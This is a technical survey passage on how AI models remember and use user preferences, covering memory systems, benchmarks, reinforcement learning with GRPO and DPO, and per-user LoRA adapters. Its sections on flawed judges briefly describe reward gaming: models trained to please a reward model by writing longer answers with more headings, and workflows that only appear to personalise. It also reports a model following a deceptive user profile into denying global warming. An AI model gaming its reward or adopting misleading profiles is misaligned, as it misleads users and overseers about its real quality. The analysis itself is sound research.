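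Mem0 reports that the 2026 version scores over 91 per cent on the same benchmark. It retrieves up to 200 notes for each question, or about 7,000 tokens. That is about the average size of the original version's entire store for a LoCoMo conversation, so the new version may be giving the model most of its notes. That would largely avoid the problem of selecting notes when the history is short, but it wouldn't work for a user with years of notes. Mem0 also measured the new score on its commercial platform, which has features that the open-source version lacks, so the gain can't all be credited to keeping old notes.

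### Recalling a preference and acting on it

A note can also reach the model without changing its answer. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measured this by testing each preference twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, the recall test asked, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The action test asked for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies. GPT-5 judged both tests. An answer passed the action test if it took better account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory.

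The researchers took 1,000 preferences from *PersonaMem-v2* and wrote each into a history of about 30,000 tokens in three ways. The user stated the preference directly, mentioned it in passing while asking for something else, or revealed it through their behaviour in a conversation on a related subject. The researchers then tested 16 systems: four models given the full history and 12 retrieval or memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini.

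The main measure is the utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences that the system also acts on. GPT-4o-mini averaged 16.3 per cent with the full history. Mem0 raised this to 54.6 per cent, the largest gain of any memory system, while a plain embedding search reached 31.8 per cent and BM25 17.2 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history did best overall, acting on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. The study did not include a stronger model with notes, so it shows only that notes help a weak one.

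The paper's counts make it possible to follow Mem0's losses through both tests.

| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled | Share of recalled preferences acted on | Recalled and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it outright | 97.7% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| Let it slip while asking for something else | 30.9% | 45.6% | 14.1% |
| Showed it through related behaviour | 52.3% | 46.3% | 24.2% |

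Mem0 recalled passing remarks least often. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions sneezing in the park. The conversation is about the email, and the allergy is a detail. If the user instead describes watery eyes on windy days and asks about tablets, the whole conversation points to an allergy, even though the word "allergy" never appears.

Some successes on the action test may be luck, because Mem0 still passed it about 19 per cent of the time for remarks made in passing that it couldn't recall. GPT-4o-mini's 16.3 per cent with the full history may therefore reflect hardly any actual use of preferences.

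Across the memory systems, the utilisation rate was lowest for preferences related to health and medicine. It was second lowest for preferences related to therapy, although the systems recalled these most often. The notes did reduce the unaided model's tendency to act more readily on preferences that fit a stereotype, and the memory systems did slightly better on preferences that went against one.

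### Where the preference gets lost

Feng and colleagues also examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. They first gave GPT-4o-mini the original conversation that contained the preference and repeated the action test. If it passed, they attributed the error to retrieval. If it failed, they tested it again with the preference stated in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy." If it then passed, they concluded that it had failed to understand the conversation, and if it failed again, that it couldn't apply a preference it had been given.

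By this method, 30.7 per cent of the failures came from retrieval, 53.0 per cent from comprehension and 16.2 per cent from application. When the user had stated the preference outright, retrieval was the most common cause, at 48.7 per cent. When the preference came from a passing remark, comprehension caused 69.6 per cent of failures.

The method probably attributes too many failures to comprehension. In all 722 cases, Mem0 had already answered a direct question about the preference correctly, so its notes must usually have contained the preference in some usable form. If the picnic question didn't bring up the pollen note, that was a retrieval failure. But the method replaces the notes with the original conversation, which is harder to interpret, and counts a model that misses the allergy there as failing at comprehension. The application figure is more reliable. GPT-4o-mini could act on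 most of these preferences once someone stated them, which suggests that getting the right note into the prompt would prevent many of the failures.

### Notes that record a pattern

Mem0 mostly stores separate facts. A preference, such as a liking for cheap options, may be obvious from these facts together even if none of them states it. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, tested whether memory systems can find such preferences. In tool calling, a model operates other software by filling in values, such as the destination and class of a flight. A user who says "Book a flight for my trip" leaves most of these out. If the same user has chosen a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact car, the model should fill in economy class, even though the user has never booked a flight.

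The benchmark has 4,695 requests and histories that average 15 sessions. In the GPT-5 results below, scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both wrong and missing values. Detailed requests include conversation that supplies other values, such as the destination, while bare requests don't, so their scores depend entirely on the user's preference. The last column covers bare requests for a value the user has never chosen.

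| What GPT-5 received | Detailed request | Bare request | Bare request, new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.8 | 40.7 | 21.2 |
| Retrieved messages | 64.9 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Mem0 | 64.7 | 34.5 | 19.9 |
| LangMem (a structured profile) | 66.1 | 40.3 | 22.3 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 66.9 | 46.5 | 19.6 |
| PREFINE | 77.2 | 66.2 | 39.9 |

Every method did better than the full history on detailed requests, but retrieval and Mem0 did worse on bare ones. Their gains on detailed requests may therefore have come from a shorter prompt, which makes the current conversation easier to read, rather than from better use of preferences.

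PREFINE keeps a single short description of the user. After each session, a model proposes a new description, and a second call to the model checks it against the whole record so far. This call checks whether the evidence supports the description and whether the description is general enough to apply elsewhere, can guide a choice, and has held over time. In one example, the user rents a compact car and the model proposes "prefers compact cars". The checker rejects this because it rests on one session and only repeats one choice. The revised version, "prefers budget-friendly options", also fits the earlier sessions, so it replaces the old description.

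In a test on bare requests with three smaller models, revising the description helped only when the workflow checked it against the user's record. The average score was 29.7 with the full history and 21.5 with an unchecked description. Five rounds of revision without a check lowered the score to 13.4, while up to five rounds with a check raised it to 57.9. Without the record to compare against, revision seems to have moved the description further from the user's behaviour.

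These notes worked better than the full history, whereas the HorizonBench notes did worse than the conversations they summarised. The difference in checking may explain part of this, but the tasks also differ. Yoon and colleagues used only five kinds of preference, such as low cost or travelling alone. Each lasted for the whole history and had more evidence for it than against it, which suits a one-sentence summary. HorizonBench tests preferences that a single event has overturned. A one-sentence summary could also leave out a dislike of jazz that the user mentioned once, because a description like "prefers food and daytime activities" fits nearly everything else they have done.

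### Memory in commercial assistants

Chhikara and colleagues included the early-2025 version of ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves notes about the user, in their LoCoMo test. They pasted each conversation into a single chat and asked ChatGPT to save dated memories about both speakers. GPT-4o-mini then answered the questions from all the saved memories, because outside software could not select among them.

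It got 52.9 per cent of the questions right, compared with 66.9 per cent for Mem0. On questions about time, the scores were 21.7 and 55.5 per cent, mainly because most of the saved memories had no dates even though the prompt asked for them. People rarely ask for notes on two strangers from one long pasted text, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well the feature serves someone in their own chats. Missing dates would be a problem there too, because a model that reads both "dislikes jazz" and "enjoys jazz concerts" can't tell which came later.

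An assistant can give the model all its notes on the user at the start of every conversation or select some for each question. Giving it all of them avoids the risk that a search misses a relevant note, but the notes have to stay short, and many will be irrelevant to the question and could distort the answer.

### What the user can see and correct

Written notes, like a learned system prompt, can be corrected. If the assistant has recorded "dislikes live music" after a complaint about one jazz band, the user can fix it in a few words. Yoon and colleagues recommend letting users inspect and edit the description for this reason. They also point out that inferring preferences users never stated is a form of profiling, which a company could use to steer people's choices.

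A store that only grows is much harder to check than a single sentence, since it may hold hundreds of notes, including several versions of the same preference. Deleting a note also may not remove the information from the system. The original Mem0 keeps a summary of the conversation as well as the notes, and PREFINE's checker needs the past sessions. If the user deletes "dislikes jazz" but the system keeps the conversation it came from, a later update could write the note again. To be effective, deletion has to cover the summary and the source conversation as well as the note.

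### Upkeep and automatic design

Developers have to design and maintain all these steps. Mem0's developers had to decide how many earlier messages to include, how many notes to compare and when to delete a note, and they reversed the deletion decision within about a year. A better model can also make a step unnecessary or harmful. For example, it may be able to work more accurately from the full history than from its own notes.

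A model can design the workflow instead. *AdaptFlow* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) starts with a simple workflow and runs it on several groups of training questions. A model reviews each group's results, suggests changes, such as an extra step that checks the answer, and rewrites the workflow's code. The system then combines the improvements from all the groups into one workflow, which it can adapt to a new kind of question.

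*FlowBank* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps several workflows, because one with a lower average score often solves questions that the best one misses. A trained selector picks a workflow for each question. FlowBank's average score across five benchmarks was 14.9 per cent higher (relative) than the best hand-designed method's. An assistant might use such a selector to choose between searching past turns for a stated preference and reading a general description of the user.

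Both projects tested their methods on questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Written memory would be harder to optimise, because testing one change to the extraction step would mean replaying months of conversation, rewriting all the notes and scoring the answers to later questions. If a model judge did the scoring, the search could also select a workflow that only appears to personalise. Developers can instead keep the steps fixed and use reinforcement learning to train the model to write more useful notes.

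## Fine-tuning one model to use any user's preferences

Shared fine-tuning aims to make a model use the user preferences in its history without a reminder or a workflow. The model can learn from good answers to copy, scores for its own answers, or pairs of better and worse answers.

### Training on answers written with a reminder

In short conversations, Mistral 7B followed most explicit preferences with a reminder but few without one. Zhao and colleagues used the answers it wrote with a reminder to train it to answer the same way without one:

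1. They put the preference directly before the question, added the reminder, and had Mistral 7B write an answer.
2. They removed the reminder and inserted 0, 5 or 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the question.
3. They trained the model to produce the answer from step 1 when it received the input from step 2.

For the jazz user, step 1 might give a plan built around food markets. In step 2, ten turns about printers and tax forms separate "I don't like jazz" from the plain question about New Orleans. If y is the plan and H′ the longer history, training minimises

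loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | H′, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ′)

The sum runs over the tokens of the plan. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.7 if the model gives it 50 per cent. The remark about jazz is the only part of the input that explains why the plan has no jazz clubs, so the model can lower the loss by using it. Without the unrelated turns, the remark would always come just before the question, and the model might learn to check only the previous message.

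Each PrefEval question comes with only one preference, so the model could also lower the loss by memorising that answers about New Orleans leave out jazz. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the topics and tested on the other 20 per cent. On these new topics, the trained model with no reminder followed preferences more often than the original model did with retrieval, previously the best method. In longer conversations, training with ten inserted turns also worked better than training with fewer.

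The trained model attended more to the passage containing the preference as it wrote. The increase was at most 4.97 per cent in the examples the researchers checked, and it doesn't prove that attention caused the improvement.

This recipe mainly teaches proactiveness. The model writes its own training answers, so they can't teach it to infer a preference that it misses even with a reminder. If it invents a preference in an answer and nobody removes that answer, training reinforces the mistake.

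### Training on scores

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a good answer to copy, only a way to score several answers that the model writes to the same question. *PersonaMem-v2* uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with the others in its group. The result is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

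Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a multiple-choice question about New Orleans. Two pick the plan without jazz and get a reward of 1, and six pick a plan with jazz and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts, including their reasoning, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six.

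If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore needs some initial ability before this training can start. *PersonaMem-v2* began with 300 steps of supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion weights, then used about 500 steps of GRPO, with 32 questions per step and eight attempts at each. *PersonaVLM* (2026) follows the same order for a model that also processes images, with 78,000 synthetic examples in the supervised stage.

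The *PersonaMem-v2* training set has 18,000 questions about users who don't appear in the test. For 80 per cent of the questions, the model picked one of four options and a program checked its choice. For the rest, the model wrote its own answer, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged whether it reflected the user's recorded preference.

Training on both multiple-choice and free-answer questions worked better than training on either alone. With the same number of training questions, a model trained only on multiple choice did 13.1 per cent worse on free answers than the model trained on both. A model trained only on free answers did 18.2 per cent worse on multiple choice and 3.7 per cent worse even on free answers. The researchers suggest that the multiple-choice questions kept training stable because their rewards are more reliable than those from a model judge.

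### Practice at finding the latest information

Reinforcement learning can also target a particular weakness, such as relying on outdated information. In *StateTree*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had only 616 training questions about long dialogues, so they made each one harder by hiding it at the end of a trail of records scattered through the dialogue. At each step, two records had the same label but led to different places, and the one in the more recent session was correct. The model had to follow the trail to find the question, then answer it.

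They tested the result on PersonaMem, the predecessor of *PersonaMem-v2*, with histories of up to 128,000 tokens. Training raised the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 40.5 to 47.3 per cent, and its accuracy on questions about the user's latest preference from 37.4 to 46.4 per cent. In a control version, the competing records had different labels, so the model couldn't tell which ones to compare. Overall accuracy was 41.0 per cent, almost the same as without training, which suggests that the gain came from practice in comparing dates.

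This should help when a user states a change of mind outright, but it's less clear that it would help when the user only implies one.

### The comparison with GPT-5

After training with GRPO, Qwen3-4B answered 53.8 per cent of the *PersonaMem-v2* multiple-choice questions correctly and 56.0 per cent of the free-answer questions. GPT-5-Chat, a much larger model, got 45.6 and 46.2 per cent.

However, Qwen3-4B was trained on thousands of questions like those in the test, while GPT-5-Chat was not. The test users were new, but the questions had the same format and revealed preferences in the same ways. GPT-5 also wrote all the questions, so Qwen3-4B could have learned patterns in GPT-5's writing, such as which details it hides in an email or how it words the right option. Testing the trained model without the user's history would show how much of its score comes from these patterns.

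GPT-5-Chat supplied the rewards in training and also scored the free answers in the test, so Qwen3-4B had been trained to write answers that this judge accepts. That may have contributed to its lead of 9.8 points on free answers, but it can't explain its lead of 8.2 points on multiple choice, which needs no judge.

GPT-5 mini and o4-mini were the strongest untrained models, ahead of GPT-5-Chat. The paper reports a range of 37 to 48 per cent for large untrained models in one place and 40 to 55 per cent for the GPT-5 models in another. If the higher range is right, the best untrained model roughly matched the trained one. In Hayashi and Shin's later test, Claude Opus 5.5 also roughly matched the trained model, with no special training.

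The result shows that training can greatly improve a small model's ability to infer preferences from passing remarks, at least on one benchmark. It doesn't establish that a small model can understand users better than GPT-5 in general.

### Training a model to write its own memory

*PersonaMem-v2* also trained Qwen3-4B to answer from notes instead of the full history. The system cuts the history into chunks C₁ to C_T of up to 5,000 tokens. The model reads one chunk at a time along with its previous notes, and writes a new version of the notes:

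Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here f is the language model and Mᵢ is the memory after chunk i, which can't exceed 2,048 tokens. A history of 32,000 tokens takes eight updates. The same model then answers the question q from the final memory alone:

ŷ = f(M_T, q)

As with other written memory, the model doesn't see the question while it writes. It also can't go back to an earlier chunk. If the remark about jazz is in chunk 3, the model has to keep it in memory through the five later updates.

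Only the final answer gets a reward. GRPO turns this reward into an advantage, as before, and applies it to all eight updates that led to the answer. If "dislikes jazz" stays in memory and the New Orleans plan succeeds, training makes both the update that recorded the remark and the updates that kept it more likely.

With this memory, the model got 55.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 60.7 per cent of the free-answer questions right. It scored 1.4 points higher than the model trained on full histories on multiple choice, which could be chance, and 4.7 points higher on free answers. The judge that graded the free answers had also supplied the rewards for them in training, so the larger gain may partly reflect a better fit to the judge.

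Still, the notes worked at least as well as the full history, with about a sixteenth of the text. Qwen3-4B was trained on thousands of examples of what its benchmark asks about, while the models that did worse with their own notes on HorizonBench had not been trained on the kind of question that would follow. One of Qwen3-4B's notes records that a user likes outdoor activities in spring but avoids grassy and flowery places because of a mild pollen allergy. Linking the allergy to the decisions it affects could help with a later question about picnics.

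### Which update deserves the credit

Giving every update the same advantage makes learning slow. Suppose the model records the user's dislike of jazz in update 3, drops it in update 5 and then recommends a jazz club. All eight updates get the same negative advantage, including the one that recorded the preference correctly. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because good updates lead to success more often than bad ones. But this takes a lot of data.

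*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that a long history can contain hundreds of useful facts but only a few questions. If no question needs a note, the model gets no feedback on it. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, since the model may have left the fact out, worded it badly, failed to retrieve it or misread it. The system therefore asks extra questions and scores the notes on each chunk of the history separately. It makes eight attempts at each chunk, and the attempt with the best notes becomes the starting point for the next chunk.

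Other methods score the steps themselves. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a reward model to do this, starting from rules that give credit when a search finds missing evidence or a new note stores it. *DeltaMem* (2026) compares the notes after each session with a model-generated target version.

*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit among individual tokens. A model compares successful and failed attempts and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for good notes, with a shared part and additions for particular users. For a user who often changes their mind, the rubric might treat preferences older than two conversations as outdated. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how likely each token of the notes is, given the rubric. If the rubric makes a token more likely, the token's advantage grows by up to 14 per cent. This increase applies only to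 successful attempts, so the rubric never causes a failed attempt to be treated as a success.

They compared several methods, using Qwen2.5 7B for those in the table. The trained methods learned from 423 PersonaMem questions and no PrefEval questions.

| What the model answered from | PersonaMem | PrefEval, explicit | PrefEval, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 45.2% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
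| Retrieved passages | 54.2% | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| Mem0's notes | 48.5% | 59.1% | 48.8% |
| Notes, trained on the final answer (MemAgent) | 61.4% | 77.4% | 64.4% |
| Notes, trained with rubrics | 76.8% | 87.6% | 70.7% |

The PrefEval scores compare trained and untrained notes more fairly than the PersonaMem scores, which favour the trained methods because the same 20 users appear in training and testing. On PrefEval, MemAgent, whose training method *PersonaMem-v2* also follows, scored 18.3 points higher than Mem0 on explicit preferences and 15.6 points higher on implicit ones. Only 166 of the 589 PersonaMem questions were not used in training, so each score on those unseen questions has a standard error of more than three points.

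The rubric helped only when the researchers limited its use. Ordinary GRPO, which doesn't use the rubric to adjust the advantage, reached 62.2 per cent accuracy on PersonaMem. Accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent when the researchers applied the rubric to failed attempts as well as successful ones. A mistaken rubric can put most of the blame for a failed attempt on a note that was correct, whereas on a successful attempt it only gives extra credit to the wrong token.

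### Training a model to follow a profile

To make models follow a description of the user more reliably, Balepur and colleagues added the descriptions that Llama 3.1 405B had inferred from chosen answers to the training data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with the question and this description as input x, first to write the chosen answer y⁺ and then with DPO to favour it over the rejected answer y⁻:

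loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it was before DPO, and β controls how far π can move from π₀. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to −log σ(0.46) ≈ 0.49. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or new answers during training.

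The researchers compared this model with one trained by ordinary DPO, and gave both the same descriptions during the test. On average across ten comparisons, a model judge rated the new model's answers as better personalised 43.4 per cent of the time and the ordinary DPO model's 29.3 per cent, with ties for the rest. The new model's advantage was clearest for uncommon needs. For common needs in one set of dialogues, the ordinary DPO model won slightly more often, probably because the majority's choices already reflect those needs.

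Ten computer science students also wrote their own descriptions and rated the answers. They rated the new model's answers significantly higher for personalisation and not clearly lower for how well they answered the question.

The training data contained only relevant, harmless descriptions of users, but the model learned to follow irrelevant or harmful ones too. Given a description of a liar who wanted to mislead others, it denied that global warming was increasing. When a user who loved curry asked for help remembering the word "venality", it suggested "venom curry". Balepur and colleagues propose adding training examples in which the model should not adapt to the description.

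### Separate rewards for quality and preference

An agent that plans a trip takes many steps, and users may disagree about the steps as well as the result. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt one reward for general quality and another for how well it suits the user. A day in Tokyo built around museums and one built around anime might be equally good plans, but a user may want only one of them.

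Preference rewards can be hard to compare across users. If one user's plans usually score 0.8 and another's 0.3, a score of 0.5 is poor for the first user and good for the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a running mean m and variance v of each user's preference rewards during training, and use them to set a baseline b:

b = max( group mean, m − γ√v ) and A = (R − b) / √v

The constant γ controls how far below the user's usual score the baseline can fall. Suppose the usual score is 0.8, √v is 0.1 and γ is 1, so the baseline is at least 0.7. If a group of plans averages 0.4 and the best scores 0.5, ordinary GRPO gives the best plan a positive advantage because it scores above the group's average. With the 0.7 baseline, its advantage is (0.5 − 0.7) / 0.1 = −2, because it is still a bad plan for this user. The method then takes a weighted sum of this advantage and the advantage for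 general quality. All users share the resulting model.

On ETAPP, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.771 out of 1 with the full system. Replacing the new method with ordinary GRPO lowered this to 0.723. Keeping the separate rewards but dropping the users' running averages gave 0.725, so nearly all of the improvement over GRPO depended on the averages. Removing the system's memory of useful skills lowered the score further, to 0.701.

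Fifteen human experts rated answers to 20 of the tasks and gave the system the highest average score. Its lead was largest in relevance to the user. The other systems included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much older than today's leading models.

### When the judge is wrong

A flawed judge makes test scores misleading, but it does more damage in training, where each update moves the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

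*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured one such flaw with 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions. Only one answer in each pair used the person's stored memories. In the 291 comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67.2 per cent of the time, and Skywork, a ready-made reward model that also received the memories, chose it 81.1 per cent of the time.

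Suppose half the answers in a large GRPO group use memories, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 at these rates. With Skywork's choices as the reward, answers with memories have an average advantage of (0.811 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.62. With the participants' own choices, it is −0.10. Training on Skywork's choices would push the model strongly towards using memories, even though the participants slightly preferred answers without them.

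The researchers trained a judge on people's choices, using 12 features of the answers. It predicted the participants' choices with 72.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.1 per cent for GPT-5.2. This is close to the practical limit, because people who repeated the task three days later made the same choice in only 73.9 per cent of the cases where they had felt strongly. But the judge gave the most weight to the number of headings and the length of the answer, so an assistant trained to raise its score could write longer answers with more headings, whether or not they suited the user. The researchers leave such training to future work.

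Training with the wrong reward can make a model worse. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with several rewards and tested it on LoCoMo, where it had scored 44.3 per cent before any training. Training with ROUGE-L, which rewards words shared with the right answer, lowered the score to 42.6 per cent. The score rose to 47.8 per cent when the reward required an exact match with the right answer, 48.7 per cent with a model judge, and 49.6 per cent when either was enough. The differences among these three scores are small enough to be chance.

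Using an incomplete learned reward model can also be worse than using none. Zhang and colleagues used a learned reward model alongside a language model's scores. Removing the learned model entirely lowered the ETAPP score by only 0.010, while removing just the part meant to capture the user's individual interests lowered it by 0.052.

Developers can reduce the risk by giving most of the weight to rewards that a program can check, as *PersonaMem-v2* did with multiple-choice questions. They also need a different judge or human ratings for the final test, because the judge that supplied the rewards will overrate the same answers again.

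## Training separate weights for each user

Shared fine-tuning makes a model better at using information about a user, but that information is still text in the prompt. A developer can instead store each user's preferences in a separate set of weights. The prompt can then stay short, and the preferences can't get lost in a long conversation. However, nobody can read preferences stored in weights or correct them by editing a sentence.

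### Low-rank adapters

Storing a separate copy of the whole model for each user would take far too much space. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, put the size of FlanT5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion weights, at 45 GB. Copies for a million users would take up 45,000 TB.

Most methods therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them. A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. If W is one of these, the adapted model uses

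W′ = W + BA

and training changes only B and A. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. In a rank-8 adapter, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. A condenses the 4,096 numbers that enter the matrix into eight, and B turns those eight into a correction to the output. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more space.

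An adapter for 128 matrices of this size has 8.4 million numbers. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 17 MB per user, or 17 TB for a million users. The rank-8 adapters for FlanT5-XXL are larger, at 55 MB each.

### OPPU: one adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning*, trained one adapter per user with a method they call OPPU. Training follows the usual two stages. A base model (Llama 2 7B) first learns each LaMP task from other people's records, and then an adapter trains on the test user's own records. If those records don't match the task, for example when the task is to paraphrase tweets and the record contains only finished tweets, the adapter learns to continue the user's text.

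The researchers compared the adapter with two kinds of prompt, one containing four retrieved records and the other a written profile. The first three rows show accuracy in per cent, the fourth shows the average error in predicted star ratings (lower is better), and the rest show ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

| Task | No user data | Retrieval | Profile | Adapter alone | Adapter and retrieval |
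|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying citations | 65.9 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Categorising news | 78.7 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Tagging films | 47.8 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| Predicting ratings (error) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Writing headlines | 18.6 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Writing scholarly titles | 47.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

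The adapter alone beat retrieval on only two of the seven tasks, ratings and scholarly titles. Adding an adapter to retrieval improved on retrieval alone in every task, though sometimes by very little. Some of these differences amount to very few questions. On the citation task, for example, retrieval answered just one more of the 123 questions correctly than the adapter did.

The test favoured adapters because it used the 100 people with the longest records for each task. The average record ranged from 56 films to 960 product reviews, depending on the task. In a smaller test with less active users, OPPU still did better than the prompts, but its lead was larger for people with longer histories.

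Adapters were most useful when no past record resembled the present question. In a test that kept only the 100 records from each user that were least similar to the question, retrieving one record gave 62.6 per cent accuracy on citations, which is worse than using no user data, while the adapter stayed at 68.3 per cent. An adapter trains on all the records, so it can pick up a habit that no single record reveals. In one example, a user often tagged films as "based on a book". Retrieval found no closely matching film and led to the wrong tag, while the model with the adapter chose the right one.

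### Retrieval against per-user training

Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with per-user adapters on LaMP, without limiting the test to the most active users. Relative to a model with no user data, retrieval improved results by 14.92 per cent on average, per-user adapters by 1.07 per cent, and the two together by 15.98 per cent.

The retrieval figure uses the best search method for each task, usually the trained selector that picks among several answers. But plain BM25 also did much better than the adapters, with an average gain of about 9 per cent on the tasks' main measures.

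The adapters did much worse than in the OPPU experiment partly because they had less to learn from. The average user had 16 tweets or 205 news articles, compared with 121 and 270 in the OPPU test. Salemi and Zamani also kept each user's data completely separate for privacy, so an adapter had to learn the task as well as the person's habits. For the citation task, they trained the adapter to write abstracts from the titles of the user's papers. This raised its accuracy at choosing between two citations only from 50.2 to 50.6 per cent, about the level of guessing, whereas retrieval reached 67.2 per cent.

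Users with longer records tended to gain more from adapters and less from retrieval. Scholarly titles were an exception, perhaps because senior researchers have long publication lists full of papers their co-authors wrote. In 17 of the 18 cases where an adapter made the titles worse, the user was not the main author of most of the papers on their list. An assistant could have the same problem if a family shares an account.

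In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran OPPU on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. OPPU beat retrieval on citations, film tags and ratings, but scored slightly lower than retrieval on all three writing tasks. On scholarly titles, where OPPU had beaten retrieval with Llama 2, its ROUGE-1 score with Qwen3-8B was the same as the model's score without user data.

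### Generating an adapter without training it

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. It can read a user's history and produce an adapter in one pass. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, on data from many people, and it can then produce adapters for new users without further training.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, built a system called Profile-to-PEFT that works in three steps:

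1. A language model summarises the user's history, and a search adds the two past records most relevant to the present question.
2. An embedding model turns this text into a vector.
3. The hypernetwork combines the vector with a label for each position in the language model and outputs the matrices A and B for that position.

During training, the system attaches the generated adapter to the language model and measures how well the model predicts the same user's later records. It uses the prediction error to update only the hypernetwork. Over many users, the hypernetwork learns which corrections to generate for each kind of profile.

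With Qwen2.5 7B and users who were not in the training data, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0 per cent accuracy on the classification tasks. Putting the full history in the prompt gave 57.5 per cent, OPPU 56.8 per cent and a written profile 56.5 per cent. On the writing tasks, Profile-to-PEFT's average ROUGE-1 score was 32.2, compared with 31.2 for the written profile and 30.1 for OPPU. Its lead over the written profile came entirely from paraphrasing tweets, as both methods averaged 29.9 on the other five writing tasks.

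Step 1 searches for records relevant to the question, so the adapter can change with every question. Profile-to-PEFT is therefore partly a retrieval method, and its scores don't show how well one fixed adapter would work for a user.

### When two measures disagree

Researchers at Google tested hypernetworks that do produce one lasting adapter per user, for models small enough to run on a phone. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, compared four ways to write Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and scholarly titles as a particular person would:

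- one adapter for everyone, with no information about the user;
- one adapter for everyone, trained to make use of up to eight of the user's past texts in the prompt, which is a form of shared fine-tuning;
- an adapter trained separately on each user's eight texts;
- an adapter that a hypernetwork generated from the same eight texts.

The hypernetwork moves most of the computing to a single training stage that doesn't take place on the phone. These are the results for Gemma 3 1B with rank-32 adapters:

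| Method | Reviews: ROUGE-1 | Reviews: cross-entropy | Posts: ROUGE-1 | Posts: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same adapter, no user data | 33.41 | 2.833 | 26.86 | 3.000 |
| Same adapter, user's texts in the prompt | 33.81 | 2.786 | 26.66 | 2.966 |
| Adapter trained per user | 33.51 | 2.830 | 26.94 | 2.999 |
| Adapter from hypernetwork | 34.79 | 2.839 | 28.23 | 3.034 |

Cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises, measures how well a model predicts the text the user wrote. It is averaged over the tokens, and lower is better. For reviews and posts, putting the user's texts in the prompt gave the lowest cross-entropy with both Gemma models and both adapter sizes. For titles, it was about level with the hypernetwork. However, the hypernetwork had the highest ROUGE-1 score in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model and adapter size, and was 0.02 points behind the best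 method in the other.

The two measures conflict most clearly on the Reddit posts. Compared with the adapter that had no user data, the hypernetwork wrote posts that shared more words with the real post (a higher ROUGE-1 score) for 83 per cent of users, but it was better at predicting the real post (a lower cross-entropy) for only 5 per cent.

This is possible because cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts each token from the user's real text up to that point. ROUGE scores a whole text that the model writes by itself, so it also depends on the text's length, the sampling method, and whether early mistakes cause later ones. A model can predict a person's next word well and still imitate them poorly. It can also raise its ROUGE score by using words that are common in everyone's posts.

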